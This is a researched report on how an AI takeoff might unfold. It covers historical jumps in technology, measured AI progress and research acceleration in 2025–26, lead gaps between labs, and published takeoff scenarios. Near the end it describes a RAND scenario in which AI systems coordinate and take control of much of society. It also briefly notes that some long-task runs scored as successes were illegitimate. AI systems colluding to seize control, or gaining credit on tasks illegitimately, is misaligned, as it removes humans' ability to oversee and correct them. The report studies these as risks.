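But Hanson expects computers and brain scanners to be ready first, and accurate models of every type of neuron part to take longest. That order is less favourable to a smooth, global outcome. Cheap hardware would already be available when the last neuron model was finished, so the jump in capability would quickly become a jump in impact, and the team with that model might be the only one with working emulations for a while. If computing power came last instead, many projects could already have the scans and models, and they would all get working emulations as prices fell.

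An emulated AI researcher could start the takeoff on its first day, so the jump may come just before takeoff and leave the takeoff itself smooth. Hanson's scenario therefore technically counts as smooth, fast and global, but anyone preparing for it should plan for a sudden start. The jump would be smaller if other kinds of AI could already do most human work when the first emulation arrived.

### Limits from physical experiments

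In both scenarios, people or machines have to build things, and perhaps invent new ways of building them. Hendrik Luuk, a machine learning researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that there is a limit to how much intelligence can speed up invention, because a more intelligent researcher makes better guesses about which idea to test but can't make each test run faster.

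In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability $b$ and otherwise picks at random. If a share $q$ of the available ideas would work, the chance of success on each test is

$$b + (1-b)q$$

The table compares a superintelligent researcher, whose $b$ is 0.9, with an ordinary one, whose $b$ is 0.1.

| Share of ideas that would work | Superintelligent researcher's success rate | Ordinary researcher's success rate | Speed-up |
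|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90% | 11% | 8.3 |

The speed-up never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare good ideas become. Luuk also simulated researchers working through a series of discoveries. Each test took one unit of time in the digital case and 100 in the physical case. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 900 units to finish in the physical case, compared with nine in the digital one. Luuk concludes that a physical explosion would happen slowly, over months or years.

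The limit of nine follows from the numbers Luuk assigned to the two researchers, and nobody has measured a human scientist's $b$. The simulations also include much weaker researchers, for whom the theoretical ceiling is 100 or 1,000. The model also assumes that researchers test one idea at a time and that intelligence never helps them design a faster or more informative test. Real laboratories can run many experiments at once, and AI could help build more laboratories.

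Even if the limit is right, it still allows a fast takeoff in the sense used here. A ninefold speed-up would turn ten years of chip research into just over 13 months, and Luuk is arguing against a takeoff of weeks or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that progress will be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, but they still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

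Compulsory approvals also slow progress. When Luuk required approval for some steps in the digital simulation, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because even a researcher who wastes no time on bad ideas has to wait for approval. In a full-stack explosion, such delays would favour countries that approve factories quickly.

Slow experiments would hold back explosions in chip technology and robotics, which depend on physical tests and involve the most countries. They would barely affect a software explosion inside one lab, because most software research is digital and Luuk accepts that purely digital work can largely escape this limit.

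Copying existing factories needs no new discoveries, so Binder's yearly doublings could go ahead as fast as robots can build. Monthly doublings would almost certainly need new production methods, which someone would first have to test in the physical world.

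## What past technologies show

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, but the histories of many other technologies that jumped, accelerated or spread give some idea of which combinations can happen. AI Impacts searched for historical jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results. The definition of "jumpy" used here is based on AI Impacts' method of counting jumps in years.

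### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress. Some came from Facebook, Quora and a bounty on the group's website, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for historical data on measures that each invention should have affected. They found 38 trends, including the height of buildings and American deaths from syphilis. Some trends were so noisy or short that a new record could be decades ahead of the best-fitting line without being very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust".

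Grace counts ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a hundred years, five that caused a robust jump of ten to a hundred years, and 48 that caused less clear jumps of at least ten years. Of the trends, 32% contained at least one robust jump of more than a hundred years. That share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that jumped.

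In the average trend, these large, robust jumps happened about once per thousand years and supplied 14% of total progress. Their share of progress is probably the better guide to a takeoff, which packs a huge amount of progress into a short time. By that measure, a jump is a real possibility, though the yearly rate would make one very unlikely during a two-year takeoff.

Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. A feature is desirable but isn't the main point of the activity, such as a ship's size, while a performance measure tracks roughly what people are trying to achieve. The figures come from the project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), and include jumps that weren't robust.

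| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years per trend | Trends with a jump of over a hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

One explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and can find many small ones. Christiano makes much the same argument about AI developers. General AI ability is closer to performance than to a side feature, so the table is evidence for smooth progress, though six trends is a very small sample. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years either.

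Whether a technology counts as progress can depend on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The choice of trend matters just as much. Against an exponential trend, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, AI Impacts' proxy for ships in general, had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years, and Grace wonders whether shipbuilders had run into a constraint that hadn't mattered before. The growth equation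 for a software explosion gives a similar curve when $r$ is above 1, so the ships are a reason for caution about extrapolating it.

A smooth, fast takeoff requires progress to accelerate sharply without a jump, and there is little precedent for that in the study. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Land speed records are the closest to an exception. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the record's average yearly increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the average trend. If the history is split into shorter trends, however, jumps of 12 to 25 years appear. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth rates as a quick observation that needs checking, and it is probably exaggerated because the sample was chosen for its jumps.

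### Four cases on all three dimensions

AI Impacts measured only continuity. The terms speed and locality apply only somewhat loosely to past technologies, since bombs and ships have no equivalent of human-level intelligence. In the table, speed means how long the main measure took to move from its old range to its new one.

| Technology | Continuity | Speed | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight | Fast: a single step, after a three-year project | One state until 1949 |
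| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Jump of about 500 years in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Fast: a single step | Two states |
| High-temperature superconductors, 1986–88 | Jump of 140 years in record temperature | Fast: about two years | Laboratories in many countries |
| Industrial Revolution, from the late eighteenth century | Smooth acceleration | Slow: generations | Led by Britain, then spread |

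Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of jumpy-fast-local. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the trend. *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023) reports that the first use in war came weeks after the first test. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons for four years.

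The bomb was much less impressive per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000, or $111,000 including the whole Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough, because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness. By one count that AI Impacts cites, the United States had built nine bombs by the end of its 1946 test series and had four left. So a lead of thousands of years in one measure may not have given it anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, at least at first.

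The gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains the size of the jump in explosive power, but a comment under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that physics explains less of the jump's suddenness than people think. Engineers also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to factories and fissile material, and the need for these also made the bomb hard to copy. Kokotajlo notes that even with spies inside the project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make its own.

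No country gained such a long lead from intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach thousands of miles an hour early on to cross an ocean. The first one with enough range was therefore bound to be far faster than any aircraft, even though rockets had been improving gradually. Grace points out that anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have forecast the jump. Rivals can follow the same trend, and the first American intercontinental missile flew in 1957, the year of the first successful Soviet test. If AI's usefulness jumps because it crosses a threshold, such as one in reliability, labs a few months apart will probably cross it a few months apart.

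A jump that became available to many groups at once is harder to find. The best candidate is high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. From 1973 the record stood at about 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the accepted theory seemed to put the limit at around 30. In 1986 two IBM researchers in Zürich reached 35 kelvin with a ceramic. In January 1987 a team in Alabama made a related ceramic that worked at about 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, after which the record rose about 14 times as fast.

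Seven weeks after the discovery, physicists from other laboratories reported at a packed session of the American Physical Society (APS) that they had reproduced it. The recipe needed only three powders and a pottery kiln, and by 1988 high schools could buy a $25 kit (Garisto, 2023). Leading institutions had no special advantage. The successful team worked in a modest laboratory with poorly suited equipment, and APS's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls the team a long shot in a field dominated by groups such as IBM and Bell Labs.

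Superconductors therefore count as jumpy-fast-global, but only on a laboratory measure. Garisto explains that the new materials proved unsuitable for commercial and industrial use. None of Grace's ten large jumps is a good example of a militarily or economically important advance that many groups could use immediately. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, comes closest because several teams were preparing to compete for the same prize, but it was a record attempt in a modified bomber and far from a regular service.

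The bomb and the ceramic suggest that a sudden advance stays local when it depends on secret knowledge and expensive factories, and spreads when someone publishes an inexpensive way to reproduce it. An AI algorithm that ran on ordinary chips would be more like the ceramic, because others could use it without building expensive factories.

The Industrial Revolution had no comparable jump in total output, as Davidson's comparison of successive doublings showed. Even Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is hard to see in the wider production figures. AI Impacts estimates that it brought 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at once in the amount of cotton a worker could clean per day, but American cotton production had been growing just as fast before the gin as after it.

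Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to Forethought, but never came close to half. Kokotajlo writes that England passed laws to keep its technology from spreading abroad, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Britain also had many competing firms, so no single project was ever ahead of everyone else combined. The Industrial Revolution was therefore smooth-slow-global throughout, with a national lead that eroded as other countries industrialised.

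### Why AI could break the pattern

None of the four cases was both smooth and fast, and in none did an owner keep the lead from a sudden jump through a long period of slow growth. This is only weak evidence against those combinations for AI, because none of these technologies did its own research. The Industrial Revolution comes closest, since machines helped make better machines and growth paid for more inventors, but those inventors still had to grow up and go to school. A takeoff starts when AI can do the research and progress no longer has to wait for new people to be raised and educated.

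Grace (2015) lists other reasons AI might advance abruptly. Software seems unusually open to breakthrough insights, the basic ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and developers can use a new algorithm without building any factories. The last point applies only if the algorithm runs well on existing chips.

The cut-offs for fast and slow are also a problem, because they reflect the pace of today's governments and chipmakers. The Industrial Revolution was slow by those standards but abrupt compared with the farming era before it, and Hanson's forecast of a new growth era relies on the comparison with farming.

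### Does faster progress shrink the lead needed for dominance?

Kokotajlo's case that one project could dominate rests on a toy model of hoarded ideas and on the argument that, if progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead in the industrial era.

The evidence for the 30-year figure is a set of imaginary wars. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation would have had an advantage of at least 400 Elo points over the entire world of 30 years earlier. A chess player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. In one example, the whole of Germany in 1939 goes back to fight the world of 1910. In another, a single iron-hulled steamship from 1860 could defeat all the ships in the best fleets of 1850 together.

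However, wars depend on supplies as well as weapons. Germany's tanks would have arrived in a world that produced too little fuel and steel to keep them running. In Afghanistan, the United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and still failed to keep them out of power. The naval example shows how quickly weapons become obsolete, but rivals with shipyards could also switch to the new ships.

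The examples also don't test whether the necessary lead shrinks as technology advances faster. Technology advanced much faster in 1950 than in 1750, so if Kokotajlo is right, conquering the world should have taken a longer lead in 1750. But the argument uses a 30-year lead for the whole period. The premise remains plausible, because a given amount of progress should bring roughly the same advantage however quickly it happens, but nobody has shown it from history.

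Even if the premise is right, faster progress may shrink a project's lead. Suppose dominance requires a 30-year lead at the old pace, and rivals need four years to copy a major advance, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

| Speed-up in progress | Speed-up in copying | Lead needed | Lead held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 years | 4 years |
| 10 times | None | 3 years | 4 years |
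| 10 times | 10 times | 3 years | 5 months |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4 months | 5 months |
| 100 times | 100 times | 4 months | 2 weeks |

With these numbers, the leader gains enough of an advantage only if progress speeds up at least 7.5 times as much as copying.

Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed how quickly followers could copy a leader's technology in August 2025, in the comments on Forethought's essay about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that people dissect and imitate foreign products at human speed, so a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace equals 50 years of normal progress. Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because the copier also has superhuman AI and starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this could be nearly right if both sides had comparable AI, but he was imagining followers with much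 weaker systems. Davidson accepted that followers six months behind in a very rapid software explosion might reverse engineer too slowly, but he expected them to get equally good AI once the explosion ended. They might still have time to catch up industrially, unless the leader had already built most of the world's useful machinery.

Better AI would also shorten only part of a delay like the Soviet one, because followers would still have to build factories. A thief who copied an AI model could skip that step.

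## What AI progress in 2025 and 2026 shows

Takeoff, as defined here, hasn't started, because people still direct AI research and do much of it. But AI already does enough of that research that the past two years are a closer comparison to takeoff than bombs or steamships are.

### Test scores have risen smoothly

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for the whole record stayed at about 196 days. By October the estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

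Labs were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Greenblatt (2025) had thought this might bring eight-hour tasks within reach by August 2025. That didn't happen, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* describes progress that year as perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived, though the speedup may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. This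 report doesn't count a change in the growth rate alone as a jump, so by its definition progress stayed smooth.

Two models released in 2026 looked more like breaks in the trend. In January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had concluded that the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

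The other candidate is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In Benjamin Todd's newsletter, people dispute whether it was on trend on Epoch AI's index or represented six months of progress in 2.2 months, as Anthropic's own version of the index seemed to show. One participant points out that both readings use the same data from Anthropic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a larger figure, but suggests that much of the gain came from more or better pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, the faster pace may be temporary.

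The table expresses these gains as jumps, using METR's 131-day doubling time for Opus 4.6.

| Model and measure | Time taken | Time needed at the earlier rate | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, time horizon, central estimate | 2.5 months | 5.4 months | 3 months |
| Opus 4.6, time horizon, top of confidence interval | 2.5 months | 16 months | 13.5 months |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | 2.2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
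| Mythos Preview, larger estimate | 2 months | Over 8 months | Over 6 months |

A jumpy takeoff needs a step worth about ten years, and none of these comes close.

METR might not be able to measure a larger jump, however, because its tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI notes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact. Metavert also reports that a review of tasks longer than eight hours found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

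The timing of releases can also make smooth progress look jumpy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw a chart of only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. When the chart includes the company's internal models, it shows a sustained acceleration.

### Mathematical problems fell suddenly

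Famous open problems in mathematics show a very different pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted in December 2026, djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. By AI Impacts' method, the count was more than 33 years ahead of where its earlier rate would have put it. If a single model had been responsible, the increase would easily count as a jump.

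But several labs' models contributed, and the number of solved problems can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will produce a valid proof in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A list of famous unsolved problems exaggerates the effect, because AI would solve almost none of them until it could do something the best human mathematicians couldn't.

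djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a single new skill that might also explain such a wave. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The wave of solutions is therefore weak evidence that capabilities jumped, but good evidence that smooth growth in capabilities can have sudden effects. A forecaster who knew only that the time horizon doubled about every 130 days couldn't have predicted when these problems would be solved.

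### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains.

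The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

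METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities grow through both better software and bigger training runs. If software supplied half of past progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving software takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally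 and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, researchers have to work nine times as fast. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But in a survey published in May 2026, METR warned that people's estimates of their speed probably overstate the value of what they do. AI lets them take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

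Counts of code have the same weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits in February 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each useful piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding could only double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise means that the other work has become faster or less necessary, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

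Kwa's July 2026 note for METR gives possible examples of low-value code. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than 20-fold on minor programs that nobody would have written before and are only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Kwa guessed that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were sped up about 3.5 times. Cotra's figure of ten times is much higher, at least partly because it includes the effects of steady growth in training runs and of ideas getting harder to find.

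Outside AI labs, more code doesn't always lead to more finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026). A commenter on Kwa's note said that AI lets them test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

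METR's estimate for Anthropic largely avoids this problem because it measures how good the models are instead of how much code people write. But most of the tests have clear answers. Research also involves judging which questions are worth asking, and models may improve more slowly at that.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.) In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

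They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though their methods give a range of dates. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Takeoff, in the sense used here, begins at roughly the same point.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
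| Extend recent progress in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

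The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods extend short trends that depend heavily on information from one company. The last date also moves later if the model's runs must match a speed-up by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The same group had found slower progress on public measures than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the figure to roughly 75%. Yet the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right if AI is less capable than the scenario predicted but more useful for AI research at a given level of capability.

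Regular data from every lab would help settle this. For now, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out, the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy data that companies release voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI research and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

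### Why an early start doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff

Most of these findings are about when takeoff will begin. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's results as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The doubled pace does rule out the most severe experiment bottlenecks, because extra AI labour couldn't have sped up progress so much if experiments had already been a hard limit.

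A milder bottleneck would have almost no visible effect at this stage. The table compares two formulas that give researchers and experiments equal weight. The first puts no limit on the speed-up, while the second uses the elasticity of 0.83 from Davidson's earlier work, which caps the speed-up at a factor of about 30.

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress, no limit | Speed-up of software progress, capped at about 30 |
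|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times |

At a tenfold speed-up, where Cotra thinks Anthropic is now, the difference between the formulas is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Measurements over the next year may not distinguish between the formulas either.

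The current pace makes a fast takeoff easier to reach. If software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, its efficiency now doubles every three or four months instead of every nine. At that starting pace and with an $r$ of 1.2, the hypothetical takeoff of 16 doublings would last about 23 to 28 months. If the acceleration is closer to the factor of 1.4 that METR found across all developers, the first doubling would take about five months and the takeoff slightly more than three years. These estimates may be too long, because by the time takeoff begins, AI should be speeding up research more than it does today. With an $r$ well below 1, progress would slow whatever its starting speed.

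### Gaps between projects

Competition appears close, judging by released models. Measured against the trend in Epoch AI's index since 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and Google DeepMind from about half a month ahead to seven months behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter for locality because they limit how far behind a project with enough chips can fall. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. Closed models seem to have been improving faster than 14 points a year lately, since at that rate they would need about seven months to gain 8 points. The difference in ability can therefore grow even when the lead time is short.

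Estimates of the lag depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and gets 3.4 months for mid-2026. Their estimates of past gaps also differ. One finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the other finds the largest gap a month earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. A single release can evidently change the measured gap within weeks.

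The leading open-weight model changes often. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, first on December 3, a month after Moonshot released its weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open developers as perpetually catching up. They make existing abilities much cheaper, but the best closed models keep adding more valuable ones.

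None of these comparisons includes labs' internal models. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The gap in months between internal and released models isn't public, and it could change the comparison a great deal. If a lab's best internal model is three months ahead of its best product, an open-weight developer that trails the product by four months is seven months behind the lab.

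Several labs have nonetheless produced sudden results within a few months of each other. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof from an internal Anthropic model that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Later that month, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In early December, Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind had used an internal version of its Gemini 4 model to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

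In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. A likely explanation is that both labs' models had recently become good enough at mathematics to find them, much as American and Soviet rockets became powerful enough for intercontinental missiles in the same year. If such discoveries depended on one lab's secret insight, two labs would be unlikely to make them so close together.

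This is only one case, and the companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies also aren't entirely independent, since they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. Both are withholding their methods. If no other project can repeat the work, the two are level with each other and ahead of everyone else, which is neither local nor global by the definitions used here.

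Computing power is another obstacle to a local takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top labs together probably used less than half. A lab with 15% would have to use its computing power almost six times as efficiently as everyone else to outstrip them combined. For a four-month lead to give it that advantage, software efficiency would have to double about every seven weeks.

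### What may change once takeoff begins

On current evidence, smooth-fast-global is the most natural forecast, and smooth-fast-local is almost as natural. Test scores have followed their trends or gradually risen above them, AI is already speeding up research, and several projects are within months of one another. But this evidence comes from a period in which people still do much of the research and companies sell most of what they build.

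Continuity is probably the safest to extrapolate for language models, because their developers improve them through many small changes. The trends are much less informative about the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, because it wouldn't affect the top score on any index until very late.

The evidence could lead us to underestimate or overestimate the speed of future progress. Research may now be limited by tasks that only people can do, and that limit would disappear once AI can do them. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human staff to slow, which would offset some of AI's contribution. Developers might also choose to go more slowly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called for this in September, while METR was still working at Anthropic.

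Today's evidence about locality is less likely to hold later than the evidence about continuity or speed. The same lead in months will mean a larger gap in ability once progress speeds up, and labs could stop releasing the models and research that help followers keep up. Epoch AI also expects that the top labs may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which could let one of them outstrip everyone else with a smaller lead than it would need today.

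## Which combinations published scenarios and surveys cover

Progress in 2025 and 2026 fits smooth-fast-global and smooth-fast-local best, but two years of data can't rule out the other six combinations. Anyone who wanted to prepare for those six would probably start from scenarios that somebody has already written. Five published sets contain 26 scenarios between them:

- Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorts the long-run outcomes into four scenarios. The paper first appeared in Japanese in 2018.
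- *AI 2027* (2025) tells one detailed story with two endings.
- Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight futures for the research organisation RAND.
- CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG is the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.
- Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set out eight possible worlds for readers of *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

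The sets aren't fully independent. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as well as Davidson. The list is also incomplete, so a scenario elsewhere may still cover a combination missing from all five.

To count coverage, I label each scenario based only on what its text supports. I label it fast or slow if it gives a duration or plainly describes AI's progress as rapid or drawn out. I label it smooth or jumpy if it describes how capability gets from one level to the next, and local or global if it makes clear how the leading project compares with the others. Otherwise the label is "unspecified". A scenario in which AI never gets far beyond human level has no takeoff and gets no labels. Counting the word "rapid" as evidence of a takeoff under three years is generous, so this method will tend to overstate coverage.

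### Locality

Scenario writers vary locality more often than continuity or speed. Pavel and colleagues combine two levels of centralisation (one actor leads, or several race closely) with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives. They tested an earlier, smaller set of futures in 26 interviews with specialists in AI and geopolitics, who regularly raised centralisation as a factor that would shape the outcome.

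Two of their futures are clear cases. In "The New '90s", American developers work so closely with their government that it controls development, and everyone else reaches AGI more than a year later. In "The Wild Frontier", stolen or openly released models and widely available chips let many states, companies and other groups build AGI and superintelligence.

Other futures are harder to place. "Cold War 2" is in the decentralised row, but the United States and China crowd out everyone else, so the result is neither local nor global as defined here. "The AGI Coup" is in the one-actor row, although several companies develop the AI systems, which then coordinate and take control of much of society. If those systems act as one, the takeoff might become local at that point, with no human organisation in the lead.

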